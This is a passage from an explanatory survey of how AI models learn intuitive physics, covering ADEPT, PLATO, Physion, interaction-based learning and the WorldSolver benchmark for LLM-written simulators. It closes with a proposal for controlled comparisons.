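A third group of researchers would not leave everything to learning. Smith and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum and the infant researcher Elizabeth Spelke, propose that human-like physical understanding rests on explicit representations of objects. Infants expect objects to stay whole and follow connected paths, even when the objects are new to them. A machine with similar expectations would not have to relearn them for every new shape or camera angle. The proposal resembles Battaglia and colleagues' intuitive physics engine and assumes that the hard part is learning to find the objects in an image.

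ADEPT puts this into practice with a physics engine that its designers supply. It learns only to find objects, from 1,000 videos that contain no collisions and no impossible events. It then tracks the objects as follows:

1. It keeps many guesses about the scene, each a complete list of objects with positions and speeds.
2. The physics engine moves every guess forward by one time step, with some random variation.
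3. With a very low probability, an object in a guess may also vanish, appear or change speed for no reason. Otherwise an impossible event would contradict every guess, and ADEPT would lose track of the scene.
4. ADEPT compares each guess with the objects it finds in the next frame and gives more weight to the guesses that match.

The surprise score comes from the weighted average of the matches:

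surprise = −log( w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … )

where w is a guess's weight and m is how well it matches the new frame. As an invented example, suppose guesses with a cube behind a screen hold 99% of the weight and guesses without it hold 1%. A guess that fits the frame has a match of 0.9, and one that doesn't has a match of 0.01. If the screen drops and the cube is there, the surprise is −log(0.891), or about 0.1. If the cube is gone, it is −log(0.019), or about 4.

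Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with three networks that don't represent objects explicitly. The recurrent network in the table has a memory of earlier frames, and the other two resemble the original IntPhys networks.

| Pairs ordered correctly (%) | ADEPT | Encoder-decoder | Adversarial network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears from behind a screen | 77 | 51 | 63 | 47 |
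| Object vanishes behind a screen | 83 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| Object crosses a hidden stretch too quickly | 76 | 29 | 60 | 40 |
| Object passes a solid wall while hidden | 68 | 52 | 44 | 44 |
| Average of all eight scenarios | 79 | 57 | 63 | 47 |

ADEPT's results were also the closest to people's. Sixty adults rated their surprise at 64 of the videos from 0 to 100. ADEPT performed about as well as people in six of the eight scenarios, and the gap between its results and theirs was less than half the gap for any other model.

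One of ADEPT's failures shows that built-in rules are not enough. An object appeared on the far side of a wall that should have stopped it. ADEPT located the object correctly, but its predictions kept the object on the near side. Its physics engine included the rule that solid objects block each other, but the step that matched predictions to the image measured straight-line distance and ignored walls. Because the two positions were close together, ADEPT treated the difference as an error in perception.

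ADEPT's apparent disadvantage against V-JEPA on IntPhys's permanence videos may come largely from a flaw in the videos. ADEPT scored 73% after its perception module had trained on the benchmark's possible videos, and V-JEPA later scored 98%. Faint noise distinguishes the impossible videos from the possible ones, but ADEPT probably could not use it because it reduces each image to a few simple shapes. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues removed the noise, four newer video models scored 65% to 71%. Those scores cover all three principles, so they are not directly comparable with ADEPT's score on permanence alone.

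The comparison with the other networks also does not show which part of ADEPT matters, because ADEPT has object representations, a ready-made physics engine and a way of tracking many guesses, and the networks have none of these. The built-in parts also limit ADEPT, since a physics engine for rigid shapes cannot predict how a cloth will fold, and somebody has to write the rules for every new material.

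### PLATO: built-in objects, learned motion

Piloto and colleagues took a middle way in 2022 with PLATO, a network that is built to represent separate objects but has to learn how they move. It receives the outline of each object and converts it into a short description. A second network stores each object's history and predicts its next description, taking the other objects into account. The prediction error is the surprise score.

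The training videos showed simple simulated objects in ordinary events such as rolling and colliding. The tests covered permanence, continuity, solidity, unchanging shape and colour, and the tendency of objects to keep their direction. PLATO's surprise score was higher for the impossible videos in all five categories. "Flat" networks, which describe the whole scene at once without dividing it into objects, did much worse after training on the same videos, even when they were larger than PLATO.

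PLATO needed little video. It still showed the effect after training on 50,000 clips of about two seconds each, or

50,000 × 2 seconds ≈ 28 hours

It also reacted to impossible events in ADEPT's videos, which contain unfamiliar objects, without further training.

Because the training videos stayed the same, this is better evidence that object structure helps than ADEPT's results. But PLATO is given the objects' outlines, so the result does not show that a network can find objects by itself. PLATO's 28 hours of video also can't be compared directly with the 128 hours of tutorials that were enough for V-JEPA to score above 70% on IntPhys. Almost everything in PLATO's plain scenes was relevant to the test, while most of a cooking video is not.

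### Physion: what happens when a model knows the true positions

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of model designs. Its benchmark uses eight kinds of realistic simulated scenes, including falling dominoes, stacked blocks, containers and draped cloth. A person or model sees the first 1.5 seconds and predicts whether a red object will end up touching a yellow one. Half of the 150 test videos for each kind of scene end in contact, so guessing scores 50%. The 800 people tested, 100 for each kind of scene, were right 71% of the time.

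Some models receive images, as people do, while others learn to predict motion from the true position and shape of every object, given as a cloud of particles that includes surfaces hidden from view. The best particle models roughly matched people. For the models that receive images, Melnik and colleagues put scores at about 55% to 65% for those with object-based descriptions and about 45% to 55% for the rest.

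Bear and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting a physical description of the scene from images. The particle models' success shows that a network can learn how objects move well enough once it has such a description. But these models also had different designs and trained on exact positions, so perception doesn't explain the whole gap.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) separates these causes better by comparing models trained on a simulator's true states with models from the same design families trained on images. The image-trained models' predictions deteriorated faster. Probes could read objects' positions with 0% to 7% error in most conditions, but errors for speed ranged from 3% to 22% and were clearly worse for the image-trained models. A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, and small errors in speed grow into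 large errors in position.

Physion's results for the image models support prediction in latent space at least as much as they support built-in objects. A network that predicts the whole image scored close to chance. Adding object structure while still predicting pixels improved this only marginally. The larger gain came with C-SWM, which also has object structure but predicts in latent space.

The best image-based models in the study had no explicit object structure. They were general image classifiers first trained on photographs, and the strongest scored about 7 points higher than an older type of classifier. Bear and colleagues suggest that learning to classify objects had taught these models something about objects, but these models had also seen far more varied images than the models trained only on Physion.

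The image-based models apparently answered without using simulation. Bear and colleagues tested them with and without their predictions of what would happen next, and it made no difference. Accuracy rose by about 9 points when the models received the complete video, so they could partly recognise contact once it had happened. Their correct answers from the first 1.5 seconds alone probably relied on cues already visible in that part of the video.

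People were systematically wrong on some scenes, often because a tower was about to fall or something unlikely happened later. The particle models did not make the same mistakes, so although they reached human accuracy, they did not predict quite as people do. Bear and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the models' predictions might bring them closer to people's.

### Learning by acting

People who emphasise interaction argue that watching leaves some questions open. Physics gives a simple example. An object's acceleration a depends on the force F and its mass m:

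F = m × a

A video can show that a crate accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, but not whether that results from a weak push on a light crate or a strong push on a heavy one. A robot that pushes the crate with a known force of 10 newtons can calculate that the crate's mass is 5 kilograms, if friction is negligible. Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea in *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), in which a robot learned how to move objects by poking them more than 100,000 times.

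Smith and colleagues add that surprise can guide this kind of learning. Infants explore objects that have just behaved unexpectedly, and a machine could likewise investigate whatever it predicted wrongly.

But watching can reveal more than the crate example suggests. When two balls collide, their changes in speed depend on their masses:

m₁ / m₂ = (change in speed of ball 2) / (change in speed of ball 1)

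If two balls collide and the first ball's speed changes by 3 metres per second and the second's by 1, the second ball is three times as heavy. An observer who sees enough collisions can work out relative masses without touching anything.

In the ECCV talk, LeCun also objects that infants younger than about three months can hardly grasp anything, yet they already learn about the world, so much of that learning must come from observation. This is a good argument against the idea that all intuitive physics requires action, but it applies less to later learning. By LeCun's timeline, infants take about nine months to expect every unsupported object to fall, and by that age they have been picking up and dropping things for months.

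The agents described earlier show that experiments help, but not that a model has to run them itself. Causal-PIK and HExA both learned from their own failed attempts, but neither study compared this with watching someone else's failures. Xu and colleagues did improve a small model by training it on records of earlier players recovering from mistakes.

Training on actions teaches a model to take them into account. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict what will happen after a given action. Each had a higher prediction error when the researchers supplied the wrong action for the outcome shown. But changing the colours, which had no effect on the physics, also raised the error, so the models had not learned to respond only to physical causes.

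### Letting language models call or write simulators

The remaining proposal is to have a language model use a physics simulator instead of learning to predict motion. Language models already write good code, and a simulator can compute motion more accurately than any learned forward model. The language model would only have to describe the scene in code and run the simulation. Several recent systems do this with existing physics engines, including HExA, which uses PHYRE's simulator.

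*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder version, in which agents write the simulator themselves. Its 168 tasks come from 61 computer graphics papers. One task is a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball hits one end of a row and the ball at the other end swings out. Others involve smoke, collapsing dams, cloth and rubber. The agent receives a description of the event and files with the shapes, materials and starting positions, then has 30 minutes to write the code that computes the motion. It may not use an existing physics engine or the internet.

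A program that fails to run scores zero. Otherwise the score is

score = (visual score + physical score) / 2

A vision-language model determines the visual score by checking 20 frames for the expected events. A program determines the physical score by checking the computed motion against laws the agent does not know in advance, such as conservation of momentum or the rule that solids do not overlap.

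| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 48.7 | 46.7 | 29.3 | 17.1 |
| Programs that ran and gave valid output (%) | 82 | 79 | – | 38 |
| Tasks with a score of at least 60 (%) | 41 | 37 | – | 8 |

Dividing the average score by the share of programs that ran gives the average score of the working programs, which is about 59 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 45 for Kimi. Much of Kimi's low score therefore comes from programs that did not run, which reflects weak software engineering as much as weak physics.

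The two leading models had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.5 on rods and strands, against 33.5 for Claude Opus 5, but Claude led by 60.1 to 35.8 on cloth and thin shells. A general grasp of physics would probably produce more even results, so familiarity with particular numerical methods may explain part of the difference.

Judging a simulation requires both halves of the score, appearance and physics. GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 for appearance but 73.7 for physics, because the change in momentum did not match the forces the program had recorded. In another of its simulations, a rotor barely moved when wind should have turned it, but the physics score was still perfect because a nearly motionless scene breaks few physical laws.

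These results probably underestimate what agents can do. The agents were instructed to submit early and make at most two rounds of corrections, and GPT-5.6 Sol used only about nine of its 30 minutes on average. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the visual judge, including for its own work, though its scores correlated reasonably well with those of human experts (0.73).

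A low score here is also no reason to avoid using an existing simulator, since few agents would have to write a cloth simulator from nothing in half an hour. The more serious difficulty is getting the right starting positions, speeds and materials for the simulator. WorldSolver supplies most of these in files, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate them from what it sees, and Physion's results suggest that current systems lose the most performance at this step. Even with exact positions, GPT-6 Astra did not solve every Interphyre puzzle, because it still had to choose a good action to simulate.

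Whether this would count as intuitive physics depends partly on the definition. People form expectations quickly, while GPT-5.6 Sol's programs took several minutes to write and then an average of 23 seconds to run. But an agent could write a simulator once and reuse it. ADEPT already works much like this, except that people wrote its engine.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

The approaches overlap, and more than one may succeed. ADEPT combines objects with a simulator, and C-SWM combines objects with latent prediction. The newer *GOLeWM* (2026) also uses objects and latent prediction, and predicts both the whole scene and its separate objects. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends choosing what to predict according to the purpose, such as images for visual control and explicit variables for physical interactions.

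Choosing between them is difficult because most comparisons change several things at once:

| Systems compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| ADEPT and three networks | Object structure, a ready-made physics engine, method of tracking |
| Physion's particle models and image models | Input, architecture, training target |
| V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys | What the model predicts, training videos |
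| V-JEPA 2 and GPT-6 Astra on IntPhys 2 | Architecture, size, training data, what the model predicts, test format |

The last row shows how a benchmark ranking can mislead about why a model did well. V-JEPA led on the original IntPhys, and newer vision-language models led on IntPhys 2, but the models compared also differed in training data and test format. Neither ranking can therefore establish whether latent prediction, scale or language was the cause.

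### A comparison that would separate the causes

A better experiment would train a set of models that differ in one respect at a time. Half would represent separate objects and half would not, and within each half some would predict pixels and others latent descriptions. All would have the same number of parameters, the same videos and the same amount of training. It is important to test every combination, as these invented scores show:

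| Accuracy (%) | Predicts pixels | Predicts latent descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No object structure | 55 | 60 |
| Object structure | 57 | 72 |

Object structure adds 2 points to the pixel models and 12 to the latent ones, so its benefit depends on which kind of model it is combined with. Testing only one kind would give a misleading estimate of how much object structure helps.

To test scale, the researchers would train each design at several sizes and on several amounts of video. They would then measure whether errors shrink on speeds and combinations missing from the training data, because improvement on familiar scenes would not show whether scale closes the gap.

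Testing whether interaction helps requires a different control. One model would choose its own actions in a simulator. A second would receive recordings of the same runs with the actions listed, and a third would receive the recordings without them. If the first model did better than the second, choosing the actions must have helped. If only the third did worse, knowing the actions would be enough to get the benefit without choosing them.

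The tests would have to be large. With N independent pairs of videos and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about

√(0.5 / N)

If two models each get about half the pairs right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5.4 points on the 172 held-out pairs of IntPhys 2, so random variation could easily hide a real advantage of 5 points. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. Each model would also need several training runs, because chance differences in training can change its score.

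The last step would be to test perception and prediction separately. Every model would take the test twice, once with images and once with the true positions and speeds. The researchers would also extract positions and speeds from each model's description of the images and pass them to an existing physics engine. If a model failed on the images but the engine predicted well from the extracted values, the model had perceived the scene correctly but predicted the motion badly. If the engine also failed with those values but succeeded with the true ones, better motion prediction would not help until the model perceived the scene more accurately.
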